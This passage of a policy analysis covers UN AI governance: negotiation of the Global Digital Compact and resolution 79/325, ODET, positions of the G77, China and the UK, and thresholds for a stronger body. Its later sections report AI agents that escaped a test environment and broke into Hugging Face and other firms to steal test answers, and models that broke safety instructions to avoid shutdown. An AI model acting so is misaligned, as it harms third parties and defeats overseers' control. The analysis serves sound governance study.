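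Two weeks later the EU told the Geneva Dialogue that recent developments in frontier AI had shown the importance of "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness" (*Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). This clearly endorsed the aim behind Function 6, but the EU proposed no mechanism, and the rest of its statement was mainly about innovation, trustworthy AI and independent science. In its view, governments were making major decisions based on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure, and the Panel could give them a better basis.

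### What the G77 wanted first

At the June briefing, Uruguay asked the co-chairs a long list of questions on behalf of the G77, none of them about incident reporting or emergencies. It asked how developing countries could get fair access to AI technology and infrastructure, who would finance it, and how they could overcome barriers from intellectual property and limited access to data. It also asked how the Panel would reflect conditions in different regions and feed its findings into UN negotiations.

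A good argument for this order of priorities is that a warning is of limited use to a government with nobody who can understand or act on it. Uganda's delegate called the Panel a "critical global early warning system", but said that developing countries lacked the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI. Morocco observed that governments had until then learned about AI from the companies that build it. Nepal complained that countries were adopting systems from abroad without any international means of assessing them. Local expertise would help with each of these problems in ordinary times as well as in a crisis.

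Developing countries also worried that a focus on danger would draw attention away from AI's benefits. Losing control of a frontier model can seem a remote concern to a government whose schools have no internet connection. India accepted that the Panel should examine risks rigorously but did not want it to focus only on them. It asked for equal attention to health, education, farming and public services, where AI might do more immediate good.

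However, capacity takes years to build, and an attack could come first. The poorest countries would then depend most on outside help, so they have more to gain from an emergency arrangement than countries that can handle an attack themselves. The G77 could have asked for both capacity support and an emergency arrangement. A promise to send specialists to a country under attack would itself be a form of capacity support and would cost much less than new data centres.

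Consultations for the Geneva Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most other groups put safety first. But a government can put capacity-building first and still want an emergency contact, so the ranking is weak evidence of whether governments would refuse modest safety measures.

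Delegations from 163 countries attended the meeting. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists infrastructure, human rights, child protection and the divide between countries among its recurring themes.

Sovereignty was another shared concern. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, insisted that each state had the right to set its own AI policy and that governments should have a central role in any future arrangement. Kratsios had also argued from sovereignty, but he concluded that countries should stay out of global governance, while the Arab Group wanted global governance to be comprehensive and based on consensus. Consensus would protect every state from unwanted rules, but it would also let any state delay a decision in an emergency, so governments would need to agree in advance on a UN body's powers to act.

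### China's support for the UN and its own organisation

China has consistently favoured a central role for the UN. At the June briefing, its delegate supported a "leading role" for the UN, called for more sharing of AI knowledge and open-source technology, and warned against an AI "iron curtain". In Geneva, Ambassador Jia Guide called the UN the "main channel" and defended each country's right to choose AI products without taking sides (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). China argues that the rules for a technology everyone will use should come from the one organisation to which nearly every state belongs. A central UN role also suits China because the G7 excludes it and the G77 often supports it. Neither statement mentioned incidents or emergencies.

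Ten days after the Geneva meeting, President Xi Jinping called in Shanghai for "technological monitoring, early warning, and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control, DW reported. These words match Function 6 more closely than anything the other major powers said at the UN. But Xi could have meant national systems, international ones or both, and the reported passage does not name an organisation to run them.

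The day before the conference opened, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and many Asian and African states. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. This places it outside the UN, which is awkward for China because it calls the UN the main channel. China could reply that the UN works alongside many independent organisations. But if the new body also starts handling incidents, a government might have to decide whether to warn the organisation in Shanghai, the UN or both.

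It is uncertain whether the body will do such work. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that a Chinese institute lists responding to cross-border AI attacks among the body's functions, but this is an analyst's description and does not show that the members have agreed to it.

Chinese concern about extreme risks has also become more explicit. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The essay weakens the argument that China's interest in AI governance is only about access and influence, though it does not commit the government to any particular institution.

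### The Manchester Compact

By autumn 2026 the United Kingdom was also looking outside the UN. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to broker a global agreement on AI, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November he named it the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

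- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and are "quick to report incidents".
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham sensibly put the duty to report on developers, who usually know about a failure first. But the announcement does not mention the UN or specify who would receive the reports, whether governments would share them with one another, or who would coordinate a response. Britain's AI Security Institute was due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, so some of these gaps may be temporary.

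The plan had a domestic background. Burnham suspected that AI tools had enabled a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays welfare benefits. His government was also preparing a law that would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. The Manchester Compact might extend a similar reporting practice to AI developers abroad, although Burnham did not propose a deadline for them.

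Four international forums had by then taken up some part of incident reporting or emergency response:

| Forum | United States | China | What was under discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Took part at working level | Took part | Costa Rica's proposal for compatible incident reports |
| G7 | Member | Not a member | Incident sharing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Did not sign | Signed | Response to cross-border attacks, in one institute's account |
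| G20 | Member | Member | Britain's proposal that developers report incidents quickly |

The G20 includes both leading AI powers and does not need all 193 UN members to agree. It also set up the Financial Stability Board without a treaty. But most developing countries have no seat of their own, and the G77 has long objected to arrangements that others design for it. Burnham offered to share the AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries, which would give some of them a practical reason to support the plan.

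Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead on preventing a loss of control over AI but needs the United States and China on board. Each has accepted part of the idea. The United States has discussed incident sharing in the G7, and Xi has called for early warning and emergency response. To win over Washington, Burnham would probably have to present the Manchester Compact as an agreement between governments about their own companies, with no central body that could give orders.

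## What governments adopted and what they left out

The texts that governments negotiated show what they were willing to accept better than their speeches do. Between April 2024 and August 2025, diplomats negotiated drafts of the Global Digital Compact and then of resolution 79/325. They agreed on a scientific panel, a dialogue and a coordinating office. Early warning of AI dangers appeared in the drafts twice but was dropped both times. None of the main drafts included incident sharing or emergency response.

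### How far the final report led governments

The Advisory Body published its final report on 19 September 2024. The next day, the Assembly's president formally submitted the Pact for the Future, with the Compact as an annex, according to *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), a report by ACABQ, the committee that reviews the UN's budget requests. Heads of state adopted the Pact on 22 September. Late changes had little chance of being adopted. Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and others proposed a last-minute amendment on national sovereignty, but the Assembly decided not to act on it, according to UN News' *Pact for the Future*.

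Governments were discussing at least a loose version of all seven recommendations five months before the Advisory Body made them. The zero draft of April 2024, which Teleanu reproduces in *Global Digital Compact*, already contained a scientific panel, an annual dialogue, a fund and a Secretariat office for digital technology. It also included a call for standards bodies to work together, a promise of help with AI capacity and a separate chapter on data governance.

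The interim report had more influence. It had suggested AI assessments every six months, and the zero draft adopted that interval. The drafters also took over smaller details, such as agreements on cross-border training, testing and liability, which the interim report had put under Function 4. The debt is clearest in the revision of 26 June, United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), which set out four aims for international AI governance:

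| Aim in the June 2024 draft | Closest function in the interim report |
|---|---|
| Assess the future directions and implications of AI | 1 |
| Support compatible governance, safety standards and risk management | 2 and 3 |
| Help countries build the capacity to develop, use and govern AI | 4 and 5 |
| Promote transparency, accountability and human oversight | 7, in a much softer form |

Function 6 has no counterpart. The four aims survived into the adopted Compact with small changes, so the gap did too.

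The Advisory Body wrote its final report while these drafts were circulating. Its members could see that diplomats had taken up most of the functions but left out Function 6, which may have helped persuade them that governments did not want to go further. If so, their evidence was partly circular, because governments had not rejected Function 6; nobody had presented it to them.

Two ideas in the final report, ad hoc reports on emerging risks and voluntary sharing of significant incidents, were new to the negotiations and came too late for the Compact. But governments had left the detailed terms of the panel and the dialogue to a second round of talks in 2025. By then they had had plenty of time to read the report, so that round is a fairer test of what they wanted.

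### What the Compact lost between April and September

The zero draft would have had the panel draw on national and regional horizon scanning and, "as necessary, provide early warning". The draft did not specify what should prompt a warning or who should receive it. Even so, the duty to warn would have given the panel a reason to set up a procedure for urgent cases.

By 26 June the drafters had removed early warning and cut the reports from two a year to one, but kept horizon scanning. The adopted text, which appears in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, includes neither horizon scanning nor a schedule for reports. The panel was to assess impacts, risks and opportunities, and governments would settle the rest later.

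The plans for who would take part in the dialogue also changed. The April draft would have included experts from government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The June draft described a meeting of member states that would consider other people's views. The adopted Compact opened the dialogue to "all relevant stakeholders" but did not mention the institutes. They can still attend, but a government that wanted to discuss a failed model would need to find the few participants who could help.

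The same drafts show that governments did not object to warnings or reports in general. In June 2024 the text still committed them to build data systems for disaster early warning by 2030, and called on social media companies to give users a safe way to report harmful material. Neither measure would have required a government to admit its own failure, which probably made both easier to accept than AI incident sharing.

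The funding proposal became weaker with each draft. The zero draft proposed a fund that would launch in 2025 with a target of $100 million. The June draft kept the fund but dropped the figure. In the adopted Compact, governments only asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary financing options for AI capacity, taking into account the Advisory Body's recommendations. This is the only mention of the Advisory Body in the Compact's commitments on AI. Governments reduced the fund to a request for options even though most developing countries supported it, so indifference to safety alone does not explain the loss of early warning.

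### The 2025 drafts

Spain and Costa Rica led the second round. Their teams consulted governments in January and February 2025 and then issued a paper of possible elements, a zero draft and four revisions. Delegations went through the zero draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*.

The table follows the two parts of Function 6 that made any appearance in the two negotiations.

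| Text | Date | Early warning | Reports outside the regular cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact, zero draft | April 2024 | "As necessary" | None specified |
| Compact, second revision | 26 June 2024 | Removed | None specified |
| Compact, as adopted | 22 September 2024 | None | None specified |
| Elements paper | 28 February 2025 | Through horizon scanning | Specialised briefs |
| Resolution, zero draft | 19 March 2025 | Removed | "Timely and responsive outputs", technical briefs |
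| Resolution, first revision | 15 May 2025 | None | Timely and responsive assessments, thematic briefs |
| Resolution, second revision | 4 June 2025 | None | Thematic briefs |
| Resolution, third and fourth revisions | 24 June and 17 July 2025 | None | Thematic briefs |
| Resolution 79/325 | 26 August 2025 | None | Thematic briefs |

The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) brought back early warning. The panel would do horizon scanning and "offer early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies". It could also issue specialised briefs whenever it thought them necessary. The paper was meant to bring together ideas from the consultations, so at least one participant had presumably asked for early warning, though the paper does not name any.

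Three weeks later, the March zero draft omitted the warnings. The panel was now to produce "timely and adaptive outputs that address rapid advancements in the field", according to the text quoted in the International Chamber of Commerce's clause-by-clause response, ICC (2025). This wording still implied speed but did not require the panel to warn of risks. The draft divided the panel into 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and 40 advisers elected by the Assembly. Most of the other changes concerned who would choose the members and direct their work.

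According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), the first revision merged the two groups into one panel of 40. It also proposed a "Plenary on AI", a new part of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year, discuss the panel's work and help choose its members. The plenary would have given governments a standing body of their own on AI. It would not have handled emergencies, but governments could later have added a procedure for urgent meetings. The second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, had dropped the plenary by 4 June, 20 days after it was proposed.

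That revision also removed the requirement that the panel's assessments be timely. It required the panel's annual report to be "non-prescriptive" and the Secretariat to support the new bodies within existing resources, and both limits stayed in the final text. The panel would have updated the Assembly only once a year. The third revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* raised this to as many as two updates a year and let the panel set up working groups.

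Governments also disagreed over what the talks should lead to. In June the drafters proposed that the Assembly adopt a resolution on AI governance before a review of the Compact in 2027. The fourth revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, in July, replaced the resolution with a negotiated declaration. The adopted text provides only for consultations to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) notes that the planned resolution was contentious and calls its replacement the most significant change in the final text.

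The drafts support the Advisory Body's claim about new institutions. When a draft included a body with its own authority, a fixed sum of money or a commitment to negotiate rules, one of the next two versions usually reduced or removed it. The drafts are much weaker evidence about incident sharing. They show no sign that any delegation asked for it, so governments never had to accept or refuse it.

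The removal of early warning is the best evidence that governments were reluctant about Function 6 itself, since it was in the text twice and they accepted its removal both times. But the diplomats who led the talks wrote the drafts, and a deletion shows what they thought would pass, which is not always what a majority wanted. When governments decide by consensus, a few determined opponents can be enough to get a provision removed.

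### The adopted terms

The General Assembly fixed the terms in UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the text of resolution 79/325:

- The Panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military AI.
- The Panel's 40 members serve for three years and assess existing research.
- They write one summary report a year, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary".
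- Their co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views.
- The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside another UN meeting.
- The Secretariat supports both within existing resources and mandates. Donors may contribute more if they do so publicly.

No clause covers incident sharing or emergencies. The Advisory Body had recommended a dialogue twice a year, quarterly digests and ad hoc reports on new risks. Even where governments accepted the idea, they scheduled fewer meetings and reports than it had proposed.

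The thematic briefs are the most useful part for Function 6, because the Panel decides for itself when to write one. However, the Panel's assessments are to form one annual report "including" the briefs, which could mean that the briefs are chapters of the report. The earlier elements paper was clearer because it listed the briefs as a separate power. Judging by Ressa's reply to the EU about briefs, the Panel's co-chairs seem to think the Panel can issue them separately. A government that disliked an urgent warning could still argue that the Panel had no authority to issue it before the next annual report.

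The Panel could still help in an emergency even though its work must be "non-prescriptive". It can report that a certain kind of model gives beginners working instructions for making a pathogen and describe how effective various safeguards are, but it cannot tell governments to take the model offline. Most governments would want the facts first anyway, though someone else would have to propose what to do.

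The military exclusion is harder to work with. In the third revision, the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI, and from the fourth revision on, the text explicitly applied this limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. This excludes autonomous weapons and complicates the remaining cases. Under a strict reading, the Panel and the Dialogue could not address an AI-driven attack that shut down a power grid if a military was responsible. But investigators may need weeks to find out whether criminals or a foreign military did it, and they may never be sure.

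A government could still describe an incident at the Dialogue. The resolution invites participants to share "best practices and lessons learned", and the first of its seven topics is the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. But it gives nobody a reason to share incidents, and there is no agreed format for reports, no protected channel for sensitive details and nobody responsible for following up. The meeting is also open to companies, academics and campaigners, which makes it a poor place to discuss a weakness that attackers could still exploit.

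### From the technology envoy's office to ODET

The Advisory Body recommended a small AI office. Governments instead turned the technology envoy's office into the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which covers AI along with many other technologies.

The April 2024 draft of the Compact called for a "dedicated office", and the June draft called for a "lean office". Under the June draft, the office would have coordinated work across the UN, served as a contact point for governments and others, and followed up on the Compact. The adopted text mentioned only coordination. The Secretary-General restored the other tasks in his proposal of November 2024, and UN officials told the budget committee that negotiators had understood that the new office would continue the envoy's work. The office, ODET, opened on 1 January 2025, according to *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging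 Technologies* (UN ODET, 2025).

It has five functions:

1. advise the UN's leaders on trends in technology
2. act as an advocate and contact point for digital cooperation
3. help governments, companies and others hold policy discussions
4. strengthen coordination within the UN
5. support the follow-up to the Compact

ODET's first function could include telling the Secretary-General about a serious AI incident. None of its functions gives it authority to collect reports from governments or companies, or to organise help. Officials assured the budget committee that the office would do "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical oversight".

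Its resources are modest. At the end of November 2024, the envoy's office had nine staff, three of them junior professionals, and two vacancies. Donors had given it about $5.3 million since January 2021, more than 60% of it from the European Union and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity. The Secretary-General asked governments to give ODET $2.69 million from the regular budget for 2025, which would pay for six existing positions and ten new ones.

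ACABQ supported the six existing positions and advised against all ten new ones. It wanted a clearer account of how ODET's coordinating role would fit with those of other UN bodies, and suggested that the office grow in phases. It also recommended cutting the consultant and travel budgets by 10%. The Assembly's budget committee followed this advice, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*. For the whole Pact, governments approved $2.9 million of the $8.5 million the Secretary-General had requested. They also created seven new posts, but these were for conflict prevention.

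The budget committee objected mostly to duplication and unclear duties, the same concerns governments had raised about new AI bodies in general. Cost alone is a weak explanation for the refusal, because the full request for ODET was about 0.07% of the UN's regular budget for 2025, which IISD reported as $3.72 billion.

ODET's six regular posts are too few for an emergency service. Keeping one person on duty at all times means covering 168 hours a week, which takes more than four people working 40 hours each, even before holidays and illness. Two of the six posts are the head of the office and an administrative assistant, which leaves four. The office can hire more people with donors' money, but a service that has to be available every day would then depend on voluntary grants.

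The ten rejected posts were for a director, policy research, partnerships, coordination, policy support, report writing and administration. None was for incident response or technical analysis of AI systems, so approving the full request would not have added either capacity. In this respect, the request matched the AI office that the Advisory Body had recommended.

The drafts also show governments moving the Panel's support away from ODET. The March 2025 draft named the office, with ITU and UNESCO, as a source of staff for the Panel and the Dialogue, but the second revision named no one. The adopted resolution mentions only the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, for which ITU and UNESCO provide a secretariat with money from outside the regular budget. A government that wanted to report an AI incident to the UN would therefore find several offices with some connection to the subject, but none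 instructed to receive such reports.

### The clause on complex global shocks

The Pact for the Future dealt with emergencies separately from AI. Guterres had proposed an Emergency Platform for complex global shocks, crises that spread across countries and sectors, as COVID-19 did. The platform would have been, in the words of a UN summary of his policy brief, "a set of protocols that could be activated when needed" rather than a new organisation.

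A general platform would have suited an AI emergency quite well, because it would have been designed to get health, finance, energy and security officials to work together. That might be the hardest task if an attack disabled hospitals, banks and power supplies in several countries. Governments would also have avoided arguing over whether AI should have its own agency. The platform would still have needed AI specialists to find the cause.

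Governments adopted something much weaker. In the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, they asked the UN to "consider approaches" to strengthening its response to complex global shocks. Any approach must stay within existing authorities, involve consultation with member states and avoid duplicating the work of agencies that already respond to emergencies. The clause does not mention a platform or AI.

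The Secretary-General's office reported that it had set up an internal task team by the end of April 2025 and prepared a short paper by the end of June. The paper mapped existing mechanisms, defined the main concepts and set out a plan for involving governments. Consultations were due in the last quarter of that year. This schedule is slow, but the clause required little more.

Hoffman had warned in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* that an agreement would leave hard problems unsolved, including who could trigger a response, on what authority and with what resources. An AI emergency body would face the same problems. Waiting for governments to agree would risk delaying the response, but if the Secretary-General can activate a platform alone, governments may fear that he will use it to interfere in their affairs.

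The clause also suggests that governments left out the emergency provisions for reasons that had little to do with AI in particular. They were wary of giving the UN new emergency powers even for pandemics and economic crises, which they had experienced. Most had not experienced an AI accident by 2024, so they were unlikely to be more willing to grant such powers for one.

### The first Dialogue and its summary

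The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, just before ITU's AI for Good summit. The Assembly's president had appointed the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. They grouped the resolution's seven topics into four sessions, on opportunities, capacity, safety and human rights. The safety session also covered the compatibility of national rules, which the facilitators and most of the early speakers concentrated on.

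More than 60 ministers and 1,000 organisations took part, according to CADE, which shows that governments valued the meeting. But the format left little room for detail. The United Nations recording of the safety session lasts just under three hours, and the first group of panellists had three minutes each, which is far too little time to explain an incident, though enough to call for cooperation on incidents.

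Several speakers raised related points. Rebecca Finlay, who co-chaired the session and heads the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, asked for more disclosure from companies and for precautionary action against the most severe risks. She also recalled Guterres's call the day before for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify them. Amandeep Gill, by then the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, recommended updating risk classifications continuously and releasing AI systems in stages. He stressed that the Dialogue was "not a top-down platform". Costa Rica's co-chair made her proposal for compatible incident reports at the same session.

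Afterwards the co-chairs of the Dialogue listed four areas where they saw views converging, and the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the list. The first was that AI is promising for development if countries build real capacity and weigh the risks. The second was that divides in computing power, data and skills persist and need investment to close. The third was that human rights, especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life. The fourth was that no government or company can govern AI alone, and that the UN is a good place to bring them together.

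None of the four mentions incidents, early warning or emergencies, so Costa Rica's idea did not receive the only form of endorsement the Geneva meeting could give. The omission does not mean that governments rejected it, since co-chairs tend to be cautious about declaring agreement. A government that wants to pursue the idea will have to raise it again at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, ten months after the first.

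### The 2027 review

The next scheduled chance to change the mandates is the high-level review of the Compact, during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. In April 2024, the Compact's drafters had planned a review every two years, starting in the 2025–26 session, when the Geneva meeting took place. By June they had postponed the first review by two years.

They also weakened the promise to review the Panel and the Dialogue. Drafts of the resolution up to the second revision provided that the two bodies "shall be reviewed". In the adopted text, the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of their terms. A government content with the current terms can argue that the Assembly doesn't have to reopen them, and one that dislikes the Panel could use the same clause to try to end it.

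Before the review, the co-chairs of the New York Dialogue will hold consultations among governments on priority areas for AI governance. These consultations are the most obvious route for getting incident sharing into the Dialogue. If governments named it as a shared priority, the Assembly could add it to the Dialogue's topics during the review and make clear that the Panel may publish urgent briefs at any time. Both changes would take only a few lines of text and would not require a treaty. The Assembly could also make them sooner by adopting another resolution.

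A working emergency arrangement would need both new wording and staff to receive the reports. Under the present terms, the Secretariat would have to find those staff within existing resources. If governments began to build a full emergency capacity only after the review, it would be completed after late 2030, based on the interim report's estimate.

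## Whether AI risks have become serious enough for a stronger body

The Advisory Body's first reason for not recommending an agency was that nobody had yet made the case for one. Its members thought this might change if AI risks became more serious and more concentrated. In 2024 their evidence was mostly forecasts and expert opinion. By late 2026 governments also had a scientific assessment from a panel they had appointed, and a documented case in which AI agents got out of a test and broke into another company's systems.

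### What experts worried about in 2024

The technology envoy's office surveyed experts for the Advisory Body from 13 to 25 May 2024. It first invited people whom the office or the Advisory Body already knew, including participants in the "deep dives", and then people they suggested, particularly in regions that seldom take part in debates about AI. The 348 people who replied were well informed but not a random sample of AI experts. They came from 68 countries, and half were from the UN's Western group, which includes western Europe, the United States, Canada and Australia. The Advisory Body did not publish the number of invitations, so the response rate is unknown.

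The organisers asked how concerned people were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. About 71% were concerned or very concerned, and only 2% were not concerned at all. Half had become more worried in the previous three months, and almost nobody had become less worried. The 127 respondents who had trained or developed AI systems were about as concerned as everyone else.

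Respondents also rated 14 kinds of harm from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). The table gives average scores for five of them.

| Harm | Western group | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| States' use of AI in armed conflict | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 2.95 | 3.28 |
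| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 3.04 | 2.98 |

The last two scored the lowest of all 14. Respondents worried much more about what people would do with AI than about what AI systems might do on their own. This is evidence against giving priority to an agency that would mainly prevent loss of control, but malicious use scored about 4 in both groups, so it is not evidence against a body that would help countries respond to attacks.

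The survey's questions about risk also covered only the 18 months to November 2025, less than half the time that the interim report allowed for building an emergency capacity. An expert could reasonably have thought in May 2024 that AI agents were unlikely to cause serious trouble before the end of 2025, and still have wanted governments to start preparing.

### The Scientific Panel's preliminary report

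Two years later, the evidence included more measurements. In its *Preliminary Report* of 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and that cases of such violations were accumulating. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models were also getting better at recognising when they were being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring. According to the UN's introduction to the report, its central warning was that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities.

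Those capabilities had grown quickly since the survey. The Panel cited a study that found the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months. At those rates, that length would have grown between 13-fold and 90-fold from May 2024 to July 2026. On a test that asks AI agents to reproduce known software vulnerabilities, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Advanced models also helped defenders. With their help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. But attackers can use the same ability to find flaws that nobody has fixed.

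The Advisory Body had also asked whether risks were becoming more concentrated. They were, if that means concentrated in a few companies. The Scientific Panel reported that private companies had produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and that companies in the United States and China developed almost all the leading general-purpose models.

The Panel was less sure about other dangers. It could not say how far AI helps non-state groups make biological weapons. Its mandate excluded military AI, so it had little to add on armed conflict, which the experts of 2024 had put near the top of their list. It had much more to add on autonomous agents, which those experts had put near the bottom. The Panel did not discuss whether the world needed an agency. Guterres was more direct about urgency, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

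### The breach of Hugging Face

Two weeks after the preliminary report came out, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers, but it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI then said that the attackers were its own models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company had been testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their safeguards for the test. One of them had not yet been released. Küsters writes in *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face* that the agents broke in to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

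OpenAI published a technical account in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents had also entered other outside systems, including those of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. On 27 June, a security tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to the agents. The staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test.

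The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, to the breach. Its press release of 21 September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), sets out the main conclusions. Yoshua Bengio, the co-chair, named three conditions that could lead to a loss of control: a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The Panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents, especially as the agents became more capable and harder to monitor.

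The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and it did not treat its uncertainty as evidence that people would keep control. This is a sensible position for scientists, but governments still have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept before they prepare.

### Who could judge the thresholds

The final report did not say who would decide whether its three thresholds had been met, so governments could treat one as met when most scientists disagreed, or ignore one that scientists thought had been met.

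The Scientific Panel is the obvious choice to establish the facts. It wrote in July that it was ready to take on new tasks from member states, so the General Assembly could ask it to report on each threshold. The Panel's mandate would not allow it to recommend an agency, but it could say whether the evidence met a definition.

The Panel's independence is in dispute, however. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. This does not make the Panel's brief wrong, and its finding that basic security had failed was unfavourable to OpenAI. But a government that disliked the Panel's conclusion could cite those ties as a reason to dismiss it.

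The alternatives look worse. AI companies already set their own danger thresholds, and the Scientific Panel pointed out that nobody outside the companies verifies them. National AI institutes may see more of a model than the Panel does, but they answer to governments that want their countries' companies to succeed.

### Systems that people cannot control or contain

This threshold requires only a "prospect" that someone will develop such a system, so governments need not wait until one exists. They could use the definition in the Scientific Panel's thematic brief, which says people have lost control of an autonomous system when they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop it.

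OpenAI failed on the first two counts, because its agents attacked companies that were not part of the test and escaped the environment meant to contain them. The incident did end, so people could still stop the agents, though OpenAI's staff had passed up an earlier chance. But one failure in a test with reduced safeguards does not show that people cannot "reliably" control such systems under better conditions.

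A strict standard might require repeated independent tests in which agents escaped from well-secured environments with their normal safeguards in place. The Hugging Face breach does not meet that standard. A looser standard would be met if scientists knew of no method that would reliably control the systems companies are now building. In July, before it had examined the breach, the Scientific Panel called reliable control an unsolved problem. The looser standard is closer to what the Advisory Body's members wrote, since it concerns what could happen, and by that standard the world has probably crossed the threshold.

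A model can also be impossible to contain because its developer has published the weights, even if it follows instructions. Models with published weights were common in 2024, when the members evidently did not think the threshold had been met, so they presumably meant models that were also dangerous. A clearer test would be whether anyone had published a model as good at cyberattacks as those that developers were withholding from the public. National AI institutes could check this, because they can download published models without a company's permission.

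### Systems that nobody can trace

Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July and OpenAI confirmed its part on 21 July, according to Masaracchia's article on the website DataEthics. Investigators therefore learned the source of the attack within five days, so the incident does not meet the traceability threshold. But that information came from OpenAI. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and still could not say publicly which model was behind them. If a criminal group had run a downloaded model, nobody would have come forward to identify it.

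The Scientific Panel raised a different problem when it warned that agents can do harm "without an identifiable human in the loop". Nobody at OpenAI approved each step of the attack, but OpenAI was running the agents, so a court or regulator would know to start with the company.

Failure to identify an attacker cannot be enough to meet the threshold, since many ordinary cyberattacks remain unsolved. A better test would be whether an agent was still running after competent investigators, with help from the companies involved, had failed to find anyone in charge of it. Such an agent might have copied itself to new servers after its operator lost track of it. National cybersecurity agencies would be better judges of this than the Panel, because they can obtain network records. The Panel would also have to stop investigating if the evidence seemed to point to a military. But the agencies often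 keep their evidence secret, so other governments might have to accept their conclusions without seeing it.

### Signs of superintelligence

The members asked only for "indications" of qualities that "suggest the emergence" of superintelligence, so almost any superhuman result could qualify. The Scientific Panel described several possible examples. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that experts consider one of the most secure in the world.

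A stricter standard would require a system that outperformed the best human teams at most intellectual work. The Panel did not try to assess whether such a system was near, and mentioned superintelligence only as one of the terms people use for AI. It noted that AI systems were still weak at complex projects and at working in the physical world. Those judgements date from the first half of 2026, and models have improved a good deal since.

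Governments would do better to choose something they can measure, such as how much AI research AI systems can do without people. In the tests the Panel cited, agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on tasks of eight hours. The Panel called these results a floor because capabilities had improved since their publication. Governments could agree in advance that a certain result, perhaps completing month-long research projects unaided, would prompt a formal discussion. Developers would be the first to know whether their systems had reached it, so any outside judge would need access to their internal results.

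### A security failure or a loss of control

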